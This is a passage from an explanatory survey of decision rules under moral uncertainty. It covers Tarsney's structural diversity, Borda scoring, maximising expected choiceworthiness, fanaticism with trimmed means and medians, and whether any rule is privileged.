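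Tarsney calls the general difficulty the problem of structural diversity. He says a rule applies to a theory if it can nearly always distinguish between options when that theory is one of its inputs. The rule is sensitive to the theory if the information the theory provides can affect the verdict, and it covers the theory if it meets both conditions. No plausible rule covers every theory. MEC, for example, doesn't apply to Theory 3, because a rank such as second place can't be multiplied by 0.4. My Favourite Option applies to all three theories but isn't sensitive to Theory 1, since it would treat A the same way if A scored 1.1 instead of 10.

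### How theories can differ

The contrast between ranking and measuring is only one of many. The table below gives the main structures that Tarsney describes.

| Structure | What the theory provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Each option is permissible or impermissible | A libertarian view on which morality consists only of absolute bans |
| Ordinal | A ranking | Theory 3 |
| Interval or ratio scale | The size of differences, and on a ratio scale a true zero | Utilitarianism |
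| Several dimensions, in order of priority | A score on each dimension, where a lower one only breaks ties | A view on which duty always comes before welfare |
| Several incomparable dimensions | One option is at least as good as another only if it is so on every dimension | A view on which justice and family loyalty have no exchange rate |
| Extended number scales | Infinite or infinitely small values | A utilitarian view about infinite populations |

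A single outlook can mix these structures. Common-sense morality may give exact comparisons between providing the same good to more or fewer people, but only rough ones between works of art. It may also treat punishing the innocent as a different kind of wrong, rather than as a large multiple of ordinary harm.

A theory's structure is not always obvious. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney borrows a model that scores absolute duties at plus infinity and absolute prohibitions at minus infinity. He warns against taking the numbers literally, since a Kantian's reason for refusing to lie is not that lying is infinitely bad. A simple ranking, or a list of scores with duty first, would serve his argument just as well.

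Theories also differ in what an agent can compare across them. MacAskill and colleagues distinguish comparing units, which MEC requires, from comparing levels. Levels are comparable if an option's choiceworthiness on one theory can be higher or lower than another option's on a different theory. Theories that only rank options can still have comparable levels, which an agent can use to apply a rule called stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of choiceworthiness and more likely to reach at least one.

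Tarsney imagines someone who has tickets to a game but promised a friend, while on strong painkillers, to help paint her house the same day. He doesn't know whether such a promise binds him. From best to worst, the outcomes are keeping a binding promise, seeing the game when the promise doesn't bind him, painting when it doesn't bind him, and breaking a binding promise. Suppose his credence that the promise binds him is 0.5.

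| Chance of an outcome at least as good as | Painting | Going to the game |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a binding promise | 0.5 | 0 |
| Seeing the game when free to | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Painting when free not to | 1 | 0.5 |
| Breaking a binding promise | 1 | 1 |

Painting is at least as likely as the other option to reach any given level, and more likely to reach some, so he should paint. This holds for any credence of 0.5 or more. Below 0.5 neither option dominates, so the rule doesn't settle the choice. The agent with options A, B and C can't use the rule because she has no way to compare first place on Theory 3 with a score of 10 on Theory 1.

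### What all theories might share

If all moral theories shared some structure, a rule could use only that structure. Tarsney considers two hypotheses about what they share. The first is that every theory must at least sort the options in each choice into permissible and impermissible, because the purpose of a moral theory is to guide choice. The second is that every theory must rank the options. The hypotheses are similar, since a ranking implies that the top options are permissible, and a sorting is a ranking with two levels. They differ if a genuine ranking has to allow for any number of levels.

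In his dissertation, Tarsney defends the idea that every theory sorts options, even in moral dilemmas. Suppose someone has to choose between caring for an ailing parent and joining the Resistance, and on her theory neither is better and they aren't equally good. Tarsney argues that the theory still classifies the two options, either as both permissible or as both wrong. Scalar utilitarianism is a harder case because it ranks actions as better or worse and rejects the notions of obligation and permissibility. He argues that a well-informed person who accepted this theory and knowingly chose a worse action would be irrational, so the theory does identify the best action as the one to choose. If its supporters answer that it describes only what is good, it isn't a theory of what to do, and a rule for moral uncertainty can leave it out.

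One could also try to avoid the problem by limiting which theories a rational person may believe. Theories that satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory can always be represented by scores. If it were irrational to have any credence in other theories, no agent would ever need to combine a ranking with a set of scores. But philosophers have argued about those axioms for decades, and Tarsney takes this as evidence that a reasonable person can doubt them. If Carr is right to suspect that few credible theories are purely ordinal, the problem is smaller, but the ranges of scores she proposes for imprecise theories aren't ordinary scores either.

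### Giving numbers to a ranking

Structural enrichment adds numerical scores to a theory that only ranks options. For example, the agent could assign Theory 3 scores of 2k for B, k for C and 0 for A, and then use MEC.

| Option | Total |
|---|---|
| A | 0.3 × 10 = 3 |
| B | 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 2k = 0.6 + 0.8k |
| C | 0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × k = 0.6 + 0.4k |

She should choose A if k is below 3 and B if it is above 3. The equal spacing doesn't affect this, because C ties with B on the first two theories combined and ranks below B on Theory 3. Her choice depends only on the distance between first and last place, and a ranking has no such distance. If she used unscaled Borda points, k would be 1 and she would choose A. Multiplying those points by 5 would represent Theory 3 equally well, but she would then choose B.

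Tarsney regards this as making things up, but he doesn't rely on that objection, since people can usually find some justification for one set of numbers over another. He thinks the best-justified method is the one in MacAskill's thesis, which turns rankings into Borda scores and rescales every theory to have the same variance. His main objection is to what that method recommends. He imagines an agent with a million options and ten theories that only rank them. All ten rank the same hundred options above the rest. Nine also rank the bad options strictly, but the tenth ranks them all equally.

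The tenth theory is indifferent between the options that nobody would choose, so its Borda scores have a standard deviation of about 10,000, compared with 577,000 for each of the others. After rescaling, one step in its ranking of the good options therefore counts about 58 times as much as a step on any other theory. With a tenth of the agent's credence, it outweighs the other nine even if they all rank the good options in exactly the opposite order. Tarsney thinks a hundredth would be enough, but it is enough only if the other nine largely cancel one another out.

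Enrichment is also hard to extend beyond rankings. Borda scores give one answer for a theory with a simple ranking, but none for a theory with cyclic preferences or two incomparable dimensions.

### Reducing every theory to what they share

Structural depletion removes information instead of adding it. If all theories at least rank options, the agent can convert Theories 1 and 2 into rankings and apply the Borda rule.

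| Option | Theory 1 (0.3) | Theory 2 (0.3) | Theory 3 (0.4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 points | 0 points | 0 points | 0.6 |
| B | 1 point | 1 point | 2 points | 1.4 |
| C | 0 points | 2 points | 1 point | 1.0 |

She should choose B. If theories share only a division into permissible and impermissible options, the natural rule is My Favourite Option. It also selects B, which has a 0.4 probability of being permissible, against 0.3 for each of the others. Nobody has to invent a number, but she should choose B even if A scores a million on Theory 1.

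Tarsney shows how much a tiny credence can matter under this approach. An agent has credence 0.49 in a theory that values only pleasure and 0.49 in one that values pleasure and beauty, and she counts a unit of pleasure the same on both. The first option is better by 1 on the pleasure-only theory, and the second is better by 100 on the theory that includes beauty. Her remaining 0.02 is in a theory that merely ranks the first option higher. Depletion favours the first option by 0.51 to 0.49, although she is 98% sure that one of the two comparable theories is true, and those two theories taken together strongly favour the second option.

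Depletion can also leave the agent worse off on every theory, even if the theories share no unit. Suppose she has equal credence in three theories and faces three choices in turn. In each choice, the majority option is worth 1 on two theories and 0 on the third, while the minority option is worth 10 on the third and 0 on the other two. Each theory is in the minority once. If she always follows the majority, her choices are worth a total of 2 on every theory, but always choosing the minority option would have been worth 10 on each. As in Gustafsson's case of the new moral argument, scores with a fixed exchange rate would prevent this.

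A supporter of depletion must also explain why factual uncertainty differs from moral uncertainty. In Jackson's case of the three drugs, the doctor has to consider how bad each outcome would be. It would be odd to use this information within each theory but discard it when the uncertainty is between two comparable theories.

### Combining theories in stages

Tarsney tentatively prefers to combine theories in stages. In his version, the agent groups theories by which rule makes the best use of the information they provide, and applies that rule within each group. She then treats each group's result as a single theory with the group's total credence, and combines these results using a rule that requires only the structure all theories share.

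In the example, she applies MEC to Theories 1 and 2, which gives A a score of 3 and B and C 0.6 each. Together, the two theories have credence 0.6 and rank A first, with B and C tied. If she then uses the Borda rule, B and C share the points for second and third place.

| Option | Theories 1 and 2 (0.6) | Theory 3 (0.4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 points | 0 points | 1.2 |
| B | 0.5 points | 2 points | 1.1 |
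| C | 0.5 points | 1 point | 0.7 |

She should choose A, which had the lowest total under depletion. My Favourite Option at the second stage also selects A, by 0.6 to 0.4.

In a more vivid case from Tarsney, a truck's brakes have failed and it is about to kill five people. A bystander can save them only by destroying the truck with a bazooka, which would kill the innocent driver and destroy a dozen priceless artworks and a rediscovered Beethoven symphony. The options fare as follows under her moral theories.

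| Theory | Credence | Fire | Don't fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only pleasure matters | 0.30 | −30 | −100 |
| Pleasure and beauty matter | 0.30 | −230 | −100 |
| Killing innocent threats is permissible | 0.25 | permissible | impermissible |
| Killing innocent threats is wrong | 0.15 | impermissible | permissible |

Under My Favourite Option she should fire, with a total of 0.55. But she can first combine the two theories that give scores, without inventing scores for the theories that lack them. Firing then has a weighted total of −78 and not firing has −60, so these theories' joint credence of 0.6 counts against firing, and she should not fire, by 0.75 to 0.25.

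The result may depend on how the agent groups the theories and in what order. Using two stages and a stated principle for grouping leaves less room for this than a long series of steps would. But philosophers may disagree about which rule is optimal for a theory, and Tarsney leaves open whether that depends only on the theory's structure or also on its approach to risk. Suppose Theories 1 and 2 both recommend the option with the best worst-case result, and the agent applies the same principle across the pair. Suppose also that the theories' zero points match as well as their units. The worst scores are 0 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, so the group now favours B. Theory 3 also ranks B first, so she should choose B instead of A.

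The second stage also ignores the size of an option's lead. A wins whether its score on Theory 1 is 2.1 or a million, but if the score is 1.9, A falls behind B and C in the first stage and B wins. Tarsney accepts such thresholds. He thinks it is a mistake to feel that A's narrow lead on the other two theories must be smaller than B's lead on Theory 3, because differences on Theory 3 have no size.

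### One calculation for all theories

MacAskill and colleagues considered a similar procedure and rejected it because it violates Updating Consistency, the condition they also used against Condorcet methods. In their example, an agent choosing between X, Y and Z has credence 4/7 in a theory that only ranks X first, Y second and Z third, and 3/7 in a theory that scores them at 0, 10 and 20. She chooses X. She then gains credence 2/9 in another theory, comparable with the scoring theory, on which X is worth 20, Y 10 and Z 0. Her other credences fall in proportion, to 4/9 and 3/9.

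When she combines the two theories that give scores, X gets 4.4, Y 5.6 and Z 6.7. Together they rank Z first and have credence 5/9, so she switches to Z. She has abandoned X because she became more confident in a theory on which X is best.

To avoid this, they "very tentatively" endorse a single calculation for all theories. The agent converts each ranking into Borda scores and rescales them to have the same variance as the scores of the theories that already have them. If some of those theories are comparable, she rescales them as a group, which preserves the exchange rate between them. She then maximises the weighted total. In this case X wins both before and after the change. The authors treat the rescaled numbers only as a device for reaching a decision, as they do with incomparable theories that have scores. They also take the result as a further argument for the Borda rule, because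 a Condorcet method provides no scores for the calculation.

This method selects B in the original example. If the six scores on Theories 1 and 2 all count equally, their standard deviation is about 3.5. Scores of 2k, k and 0 have a standard deviation of about 0.82k, so the two match when k is about 4.3. B then gets 4.0, A gets 3.0 and C gets 2.3.

The verdict depends on measuring the spread of the six separate scores. If the agent first averaged Theories 1 and 2, the options would score 5, 1 and 1. Their standard deviation is only 1.9, so k would be 2.3 and A would win by 3.0 to 2.4. Measuring the separate scores also makes the choice of zero points matter. Adding 10 to every Theory 2 score doesn't change what that theory recommends, but it raises k to about 6, which gives Theory 3 more influence.

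Because they normalise every theory by its variance, MacAskill and colleagues also revise how the Borda rule treats ties. Suppose one theory ranks A and B equal first and C and D equal last, and another theory with the same credence ranks the options D, C, B, A from best to worst. Their earlier method scored each option by the number of options below it minus the number above it, so B and D tied for first. Equalising the variance gives slightly more weight to the theory with ties, which makes B the winner.

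### Does any method keep Updating Consistency?

Tarsney replies that the violation also occurs in methods that don't work in stages, once the agent is also uncertain about the facts. Suppose the two sets of scores in the case of X, Y and Z belong to a single theory, on which X is best if the world is one way and Z is best if it is another. Most methods calculate the theory's expected scores before comparing it with other theories, so the numbers and the result are the same as before. The agent becomes more confident in a possibility on which X is best, and switches to Z.

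MacAskill and colleagues respond by taking one average over every combination of moral theory and factual possibility. The drawback is that the agent then ignores a theory's own approach to risk, averaging its outcomes even if the theory requires her to avoid the worst one at all costs. They accept this because they think how to respond to uncertainty is a matter of rationality, and that rationality's requirements apply even to people who disagree about what they are.

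Another of Tarsney's cases shows that their method can still violate the condition when the agent is sure of the facts. All the theories in that case give scores, but only the first two theories' scores can be compared with each other.

| Theory | Credence before | Credence after | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | −1,000,000,000 |
| Second | 4/7 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
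| Third | 3/7 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At first the agent chooses X, because the second theory is more credible than the third. When she gives the first theory some credence, its enormous negative score for Z increases the variance of the comparable pair so much that, after rescaling, the pair's support for X has almost no weight. She switches to Y, although she has just become more confident in a theory on which X is best. Equalising ranges instead of variances has the same effect.

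To avoid every such case, a supporter of enrichment would have to find a natural exchange rate for all theories, including those that only rank. Tarsney finds this very implausible and concludes that working in stages is the least bad of the three approaches. His argument weakens the main objection to working in stages, because the leading alternative fails the same test, though for a different reason. The agent who works in stages abandons X because she discards information about how close the comparison between X and Z was, while the agent who uses a single calculation abandons X because an option she was never going to choose is so terrible.

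## What stops an unlikely theory with extreme stakes from deciding everything?

Enormous scores are a problem for MEC even when all the theories share a scale. Suppose an agent has to choose between A and B. B scores 0 on every theory. A scores 1 on theories in which she has a total credence of 0.99, and −1,000 on a theory in which she has credence 0.01. A's expected choiceworthiness is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01, so under MEC she should choose B, although she is 99% sure that A is better.

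This may be the right answer. If A is a slightly nicer dinner and −1,000 stands for a grave wrong, a 1% risk could well be too high. But the same calculation works for any credence above zero. If her credence in the unlikely theory is one in a million, B still has the higher expected score as long as A scores below about −1,000,000 on that theory. When a theory with very low credence dominates a decision because it assigns extreme stakes, the problem is called fanaticism. Jacob Ross raised it as a problem for MEC in 2006.

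### Infinite wrongness

Absolutist theories create a harder version of the problem. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He has credence 0.99 in utilitarianism, on which lying scores 9.99, and 0.01 in an absolutist theory on which nothing can justify a lie. If we represent the ban by scoring the lie at minus infinity, its expected choiceworthiness is also minus infinity, however small Doug's credence in absolutism, so under MEC he should let the ten people die.

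Ross considered accepting this conclusion. He also suggested that our credence in such a theory should perhaps be at most infinitesimal, meaning smaller than any ordinary positive number. MacAskill and colleagues reject the second suggestion. If Doug had zero credence in absolutism, no evidence could change his mind, yet he would clearly have some evidence for it if all his intellectual peers came to accept it after long reflection. MacAskill and colleagues also think that even an infinitesimal credence would make him overconfident that absolutism is false, since on some readings Kant and Anscombe were absolutists.

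Doug can't just accept the conclusion either, because MEC can't rank his options when the scores are infinite. He should also have some credence in a theory on which it is absolutely wrong not to save the lives, so telling the truth has an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity too. In real life, every option is infinitely wrong on some theory that deserves a little credence and infinitely right on another, so its expected choiceworthiness is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

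One solution is to score absolutism differently. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that absolutism might only rank options, in which case the Borda rule applies and no infinite score enters the calculation. They also suggest giving each option two scores, a priority score and a second score used only to break ties. Doug can then divide his credence in utilitarianism between a version that matches absolutism on the value of saving a life and one that matches it on the wrongness of a lie.

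| Theory | Priority score for lying | Tie-breaking score for lying |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism, first version | 0 | 9.9 |
| Utilitarianism, second version | 99 | 0 |
| Absolutism | −1 | 10 |

Telling the truth scores 0 throughout, so Doug should lie if his credence in the second version is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism, or about 0.0001. Most people will welcome this verdict, but the reason for it is odd. Even if Doug has nearly all his credence in the first version, that version makes no difference unless the other two theories exactly cancel out. A tiny credence still determines what he should do, and it gives the intuitive answer only because it happens to be in a kind of utilitarianism.

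Finite numbers can also represent an absolute ban, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if the value of saving lives has an upper limit. Suppose that saving lives is never worth more than 100 and killing an innocent person scores −1,000. No number of lives can then justify a certain killing, but a large enough number can justify a risk of just under 10%. If Doug's absolutist theory scores a lie at −1,000 in the same way, his credence of 0.01 gives the ban the same weight as about 10 lives. He should lie to save a dozen people but not to save five. A score of −1,000,000 would represent the ban equally well when no risk is involved, but the lie would then have to save about 10,000 people to be justified.

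### Does the parallel with factual risk excuse MEC?

MacAskill and colleagues' main reply is that fanaticism also arises when people are unsure about facts. Nobody should have zero credence that there is an infinitely good heaven open only to churchgoers, or that future science will make astronomically good outcomes possible. Decision theorists have no wholly satisfactory way to handle these possibilities. MacAskill and colleagues expect the best solution to fanaticism under factual uncertainty to be the best under moral uncertainty too.

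Unlikely outcomes with extreme stakes can also dominate expected value under factual uncertainty, which is a fair answer to anyone who maximises expected value there but objects to doing the same under moral uncertainty. But the standard solution for factual uncertainty, putting upper and lower limits on value, does not carry over. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call a theory reckless if it favours an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough gain over any guaranteed finite gain. Under expected value theory, a limit on value prevents recklessness. Suppose an agent is almost certain of a theory with such a limit but has a little credence in total utilitarianism, which has none. If the conditions of Harsanyi's theorem hold and each theory gets some weight, her utility function is a weighted sum of the two theories' functions. Because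 only one of those functions is limited, the sum has no limit, and she must be reckless even though she is almost certain that recklessness is a mistake.

Another solution, ignoring very small probabilities, carries over more easily to moral uncertainty but would leave many cases untouched. An agent may have a credence of 0.01 or 0.1 in an absolute ban on lying or in strong rights for animals, and sensible people don't ignore factual risks of that size. They insure their homes against fires that are less likely. The score of −1,000 in the first example also depends on an exchange rate between theories, which nobody needs when deciding whether to gamble with her own life. The parallel with factual uncertainty therefore suggests that MEC didn't create the problem, but an agent has fewer ways to solve it when the uncertainty is moral.

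### A formal definition of fanaticism

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) gave the first mathematical definition of fanaticism, the problem of an unlikely theory with extreme stakes deciding what an agent should do. The paper treats a rule for moral uncertainty as a social welfare functional, which turns individuals' welfare scores into a ranking of options. Moral theories take the place of the individuals, and the agent's credences in the theories serve as weights.

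A group of theories is dominant if removing all the other theories would leave the agent's ranking of options unchanged, but removing the group would change it. For a number k between 0 and 0.5, a rule is k-fanatical if, whatever theories and options the agent starts with, one can add a dominant group of theories with a total credence of at most k. A rule is Pascalian, after Pascal's wager, if it is k-fanatical for every such k.

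The words "whatever theories and options" exclude harmless cases. If an agent has equal credence in two theories that favor different options by the same amount, a third theory with credence 0.01 may reasonably break the tie. Fanaticism requires that a low-credence theory could determine the choice whatever theories and options we start with.

Szabo and colleagues prove that MEC is Pascalian. Suppose the options' expected scores differ by at most 10 on the theories the agent already has. We can add a theory with credence 0.001 that places successive options 11,000 points apart, in any order we like. Weighted by credence, each gap is 11 points, which is more than 10, so the new theory determines the whole ranking. If the credence is smaller, larger gaps have the same effect. Maximin, which chooses the option whose lowest score on any theory is highest, is also Pascalian because it ignores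 credences.

Their own example is a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. One collapsed person is in the right-hand room, and there is a 50% chance that four people are in the left-hand one. The robot's designers give utilitarianism a weight of 0.99, reflecting its support among the people affected, and a duty-based theory a weight of 0.01. Going left scores −1 on utilitarianism and −10,000 on the duty-based theory, while going right scores −2 and −1,000. The weighted totals are −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so under MEC the robot goes right.

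### Trimmed means and medians

A few extreme values can distort an average, and statisticians have methods for limiting their effect. Szabo and colleagues adapt two of them. For the k-trimmed mean, the agent ranks the theories by the score they give an option. She removes as many as she can from the bottom without their total credence exceeding k, does the same from the top, and adds up the remaining scores weighted by credence. The median is the score with at most half of her credence below it and at most half above it. If two scores qualify, she takes their midpoint. With either method, she chooses the option with the highest result.

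With a trim of 0.1 or with the median, only the utilitarian scores count, so the robot goes left. The table below shows the earlier choice between A and B at different levels of the agent's credence in the theory on which A scores −1,000. The rest of her credence is in a single rival theory, on which A scores 1. B scores 0 on both.

| Credence in the theory that scores A at −1,000 | A under MEC | A under the 0.05-trimmed mean | A's median |
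|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −9.01 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.05 | −49.05 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.06 | −59.06 | −59.06 | 1 |
| 0.49 | −489.49 | −489.49 | 1 |
| 0.51 | −509.51 | −509.51 | −1,000 |

When the agent's credence that A is a grave wrong is 0.01, the trimmed mean and the median both favour A. At 0.49, the median still favours A for a gain of 1, even though the agent thinks A is almost as likely as not to be a grave wrong. That looks reckless in the everyday sense. The trimmed mean favours B at 0.49 because neither theory has a low enough credence to be trimmed out.

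Szabo and colleagues prove that the trimmed mean isn't fanatical for theories with a total credence of k or less, but is fanatical at any higher level. They also prove that the median isn't fanatical at any level of credence. They admit that the median's ignoring stakes whenever one theory has more than half the credence may seem a serious drawback, and suggest that moderate trimming is probably the best compromise.

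### What the median gives up

When an agent has more than half of their credence in one theory, each option's median score is its score on that theory. The agent then makes the same choices as someone following My Favourite Theory, including the wrong choices in the steak case and in Gustafsson's case of the new moral argument.

The proof that the median isn't fanatical is also limited, because it starts with an agent who is certain of one theory. If she adds others with a total credence below 0.5, her original theory keeps more than half of her credence and still determines every median. Low-credence theories therefore can't take over from that starting point, but they can from some others, as in this example.

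| Option | First theory (0.49) | Second theory (0.49) | Third theory (0.02) | Median | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 50.2 |
| B | 120 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 59.6 |

The agent chooses A, but without the third theory the medians would be 50 and 60 and she would choose B. The third theory has the least credence and the smallest difference between the options, but it determines her choice because its scores are in the middle.

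Using the median also requires more information than MEC. Suppose we add 100 to both of the second theory's scores. The difference between A and B on that theory stays the same, so the MEC verdict does too. But B's median rises to 100 while A's stays at 60, so the agent switches to B. She therefore needs to know how the theories' zero points compare, as well as their units. Szabo and colleagues assume she knows both.

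### What trimming gives up

The trimmed mean, as Szabo and colleagues define it, can violate the Pareto condition. In the example below, k is 0.1 and every theory ranks A above B.

| Option | First theory (0.1) | Second theory (0.45) | Third theory (0.45) | Total after trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 101 | 103 | 91.8 |
| B | 99 | 98 | 102 | 99.9 |

The lowest score A receives comes from the first theory, so the agent removes that score and A loses a tenth of its weight. The first theory gives B a middle score, so B keeps its full weight and wins. The agent can avoid this by removing exactly a tenth of her credence from each end, taking only part of a theory's share where necessary, and averaging what remains. A then wins by about 101.9 to 99.9.

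This repair doesn't help with a series of choices. Suppose the agent has credence 0.05 in each of twenty theories and chooses between A and B twenty times. Each time, A scores −1,000 on a different theory and 1 on the other nineteen, while B scores 0 on all of them. With a trim of 0.05, she removes the −1,000 every time and chooses A. After twenty choices, her total on each theory is 19 − 1,000 = −981. Under MEC she would have chosen B every time and ended with 0. She could avoid the loss by applying the trim to the whole series at once, but only if she knew the choices in advance.

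She also has to choose k. A moderate k excludes some theories she takes fairly seriously, while a tiny k still allows most of the cases that made MEC look fanatical.

### The price of resisting small probabilities

Any rule that resists extreme stakes faces a version of the difficulty that Beckstead and Thomas illustrate with a dying man who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one for 100 years that works with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade seems worth making, because it multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, his chance of living another year is below one in 10²¹.

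He can avoid this result by refusing at least one trade, but then he lets a tiny loss of probability outweigh an enormous gain. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory timid if a loss of this kind can outweigh any gain, however large. They prove that every theory of the value of gambles is reckless, is timid, or denies that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z.

Suppose an agent's credence in a theory that condemns A starts at 0.49. At each step, her credence falls very slightly and the wrongness of A on that theory increases tenfold. If the larger stakes always make up for the lower credence, she must still choose B over A when her credence is one in a trillion. If at some point they don't, a very small drop in credence matters more than any increase in the stakes. With a trim of 0.05, this happens at a credence of 0.05. A score of −1,000 rules out A at 0.051,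 but no finite score does at 0.05.

Both sides of this trade-off have further drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless agent must also prefer any chance of an infinite gain to any guaranteed finite one. They imagine distant descendants who are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. If these people were reckless, they would probably spend nearly all their resources looking for it instead of building an excellent but finite society.

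On the other side, *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that those who reject such gambles must let their judgements depend on remote events that they can't affect, such as those in ancient Egypt. If value has an upper limit, for example, then the better life was for the ancient Egyptians, the closer the world is to the limit and the less another happy life adds, so whether to take a gamble today could depend on archaeology. Beckstead and Thomas also argue from remote events, and *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) examines their argument together with a different one of Wilkinson's. *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2023) later defended the premises of the Egypt argument against objections from Russell and others.

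The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler argument for taking long odds when other people's welfare is at stake. Suppose we can either give a benefit of 1 to one person chosen at random from a million, or take a one-in-a-million chance of giving all million a benefit of 1.1. Each person has the same chance of benefiting either way and would get more from the second option, so the second gives everyone a better prospect, even though it will almost certainly help nobody. People who find this argument convincing have a reason to give some credence to theories without an upper limit on value, and under MEC even a little credence in such a theory makes an agent reckless.

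Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that resisting small probabilities doesn't fully satisfy the intuition that motivates it. A voter, for example, usually raises a middling chance of victory very slightly rather than turning certain defeat into a slim chance. Anyone who thinks it fanatical to sacrifice a sure good for a tiny chance should think the same about sacrificing it for a tiny increase in a chance. The median handles such increases badly. If the agent's credence in the theory that condemns A rises from 0.499 to 0.501, that theory goes from having no influence to having complete influence.

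Tarsney proves that no agent can refuse all such trades without violating one of three plausible principles: preferences must not run in a cycle, they must respect a minimal form of dominance, and it must always be possible for an outcome to be better or worse. He concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should allow preferences to be incomplete, so that an agent need not prefer either the sure good or the long shot. If we extend this to moral theories, the agent who has credence 0.01 that A is monstrous may lack a preference between A and B. She then avoids both fanaticism and its opposite but still has to choose between A and B.

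## Do these costs show that no solution is privileged?

Every rule for moral uncertainty has a drawback, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt observe that none is widely accepted. The table below compares nine rules on five tests: the Pareto condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, sensitivity to stakes, consistency over sequences of choices, and no dependence on counting. "Partly" means a rule responds to some differences in stakes but not others.

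| Rule | Pareto | Independence | Stakes | Sequences | Counting | What the agent still has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | yes | yes | no | no | no | What counts as one theory |
| My Favourite Option | yes | no | no | no | no | How to list the options |
| Borda rule | yes | no | no | no | no | Each option's share of the space of options |
| MEC with a fixed exchange rate | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | The exchange rates |
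| Equal variance, options at hand | yes | no | partly | no | no | Which kind of spread to equalise, and each option's share |
| Equal variance, all possible options | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | Which kind of spread to equalise, and a measure over all possible options |
| Nash's formula, anti-utopia point | yes | no | partly | no | yes | The disagreement point, and which decisions to bargain over together |
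| Trimmed mean, removing equal shares of credence | yes | yes | partly | no | yes | The cut-off, the exchange rates and the zero points |
| Combining in stages, ending with Borda | yes | no | partly | no | no | How to group the theories |

### The argument

These results suggest an argument that none of the rules is privileged:

- A rule is privileged only if conditions that every reasonable agent accepts require it, and it leaves her no arbitrary choice.
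- Every known rule either breaks a condition of that kind or needs a parameter that nothing fixes.
- No agreed principle ranks these failures by how serious they are.
- So no known rule is privileged.

The argument depends on the claim about ranking because one rule might be clearly better than the rest even if all of them are imperfect. If everyone agreed on which failures mattered least, every reasonable agent might have to accept the rule with only those failures.

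### Is the least bad rule good enough?

Requiring a rule without faults may be too demanding. People rely on expected utility theory even though its premises are disputed. Tarsney defends combining theories in stages only as the least bad of three approaches. If one rule did at least as well as its rivals in every respect and better in some, a reasonable agent would have no grounds for choosing another.

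MEC with a fixed exchange rate seems to be such a rule, since it passes all five tests. Equal variance over all possible options also passes, but it is a version of MEC that sets the rates in a particular way. MEC is a family of rules, one for each set of exchange rates, and these rules give different verdicts. Whether the agent on the bridge should push the man depends on the rates, so she can't decide just by knowing that MEC is the least bad kind of rule.

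MEC's lead also depends on which tests we include. MEC would fail a test of whether a rule works without comparing units across theories, which My Favourite Theory, My Favourite Option and the Borda rule would pass. It would also fail a test of whether a rule resists unlikely theories with extreme stakes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note a tension between wanting to avoid comparisons across theories and wanting to respond to relative stakes, so we shouldn't expect any rule to do well on both. Which aim someone gives up will depend on whether they think such comparisons are meaningless or are sure that stakes matter.

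An agent can still act on whichever rule she finds least bad. But she can't claim that people who weigh the faults differently are unreasonable, which she could if one rule were privileged.

### Could each kind of theory have its own privileged rule?

MacAskill and colleagues would object to judging all the rules by the same tests, because they think the right rule depends on what information the theories supply. They compare this to the view that someone who can assign probabilities should maximise expected value, while someone who has no idea what probabilities to assign should choose the option with the best worst case. Each policy would be wrong in the other situation, but that is no objection to it. Similarly, if the theories only rank options, the Borda rule can't be faulted for ignoring stakes, since there are no stakes to measure.

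They classify an agent's situation by what each theory measures and what she can compare across theories. They consider seven of the twelve possible combinations and describe the book as a first pass at some of the problems. The table below shows how much each of their recommendations leaves open.

| What the theories supply | The rule they favour | What reasonable agents can still dispute |
|---|---|---|
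| Comparable scores | MEC | Whether to be averse to moral risk, and whether to resist extreme stakes |
| Incomparable scores | Equal variance | Which kind of spread to equalise, over which options, and whether to bargain instead |
| Rankings only | Borda rule | How to count options, and whether to use a Condorcet method |
| A mixture of scores and rankings | A single calculation with rescaled Borda scores | Whether to combine the theories in stages |

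MacAskill and his co-authors' approach works best when the theories have comparable scores. If the exchange rates between the theories are real, the agent doesn't have to invent them, and only her attitude to risk is still in question. But many people aren't in this situation. If Tarsney is right about common-sense morality, anyone with credence in both it and utilitarianism has to combine theories with different structures, and MacAskill and his co-authors are most tentative about how to do that.

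The agent also has to know which situation she is in. Take the diner choosing between steak and risotto, who thinks it slightly more likely than not that animals have no moral standing. If her two views share a scale, she should maximise expected choiceworthiness and order the risotto. If they don't, she should rescale them, which with only two options means following the view she finds more credible, so she should order the steak. Whether rival moral views share a scale is one of the most disputed questions in the subject, so she could know the right rule for each situation and still not know what to order.

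### Would it help to give up independence?

Many theorists think that if a condition must be given up, it should be independence of irrelevant alternatives. Defenders of the Borda rule, Condorcet methods and equal variance over the available options all accept violating it, and Sen's result about incomparable theories gives them a good reason to. Such agreement would count against the claim that no principle ranks the rules' failures.

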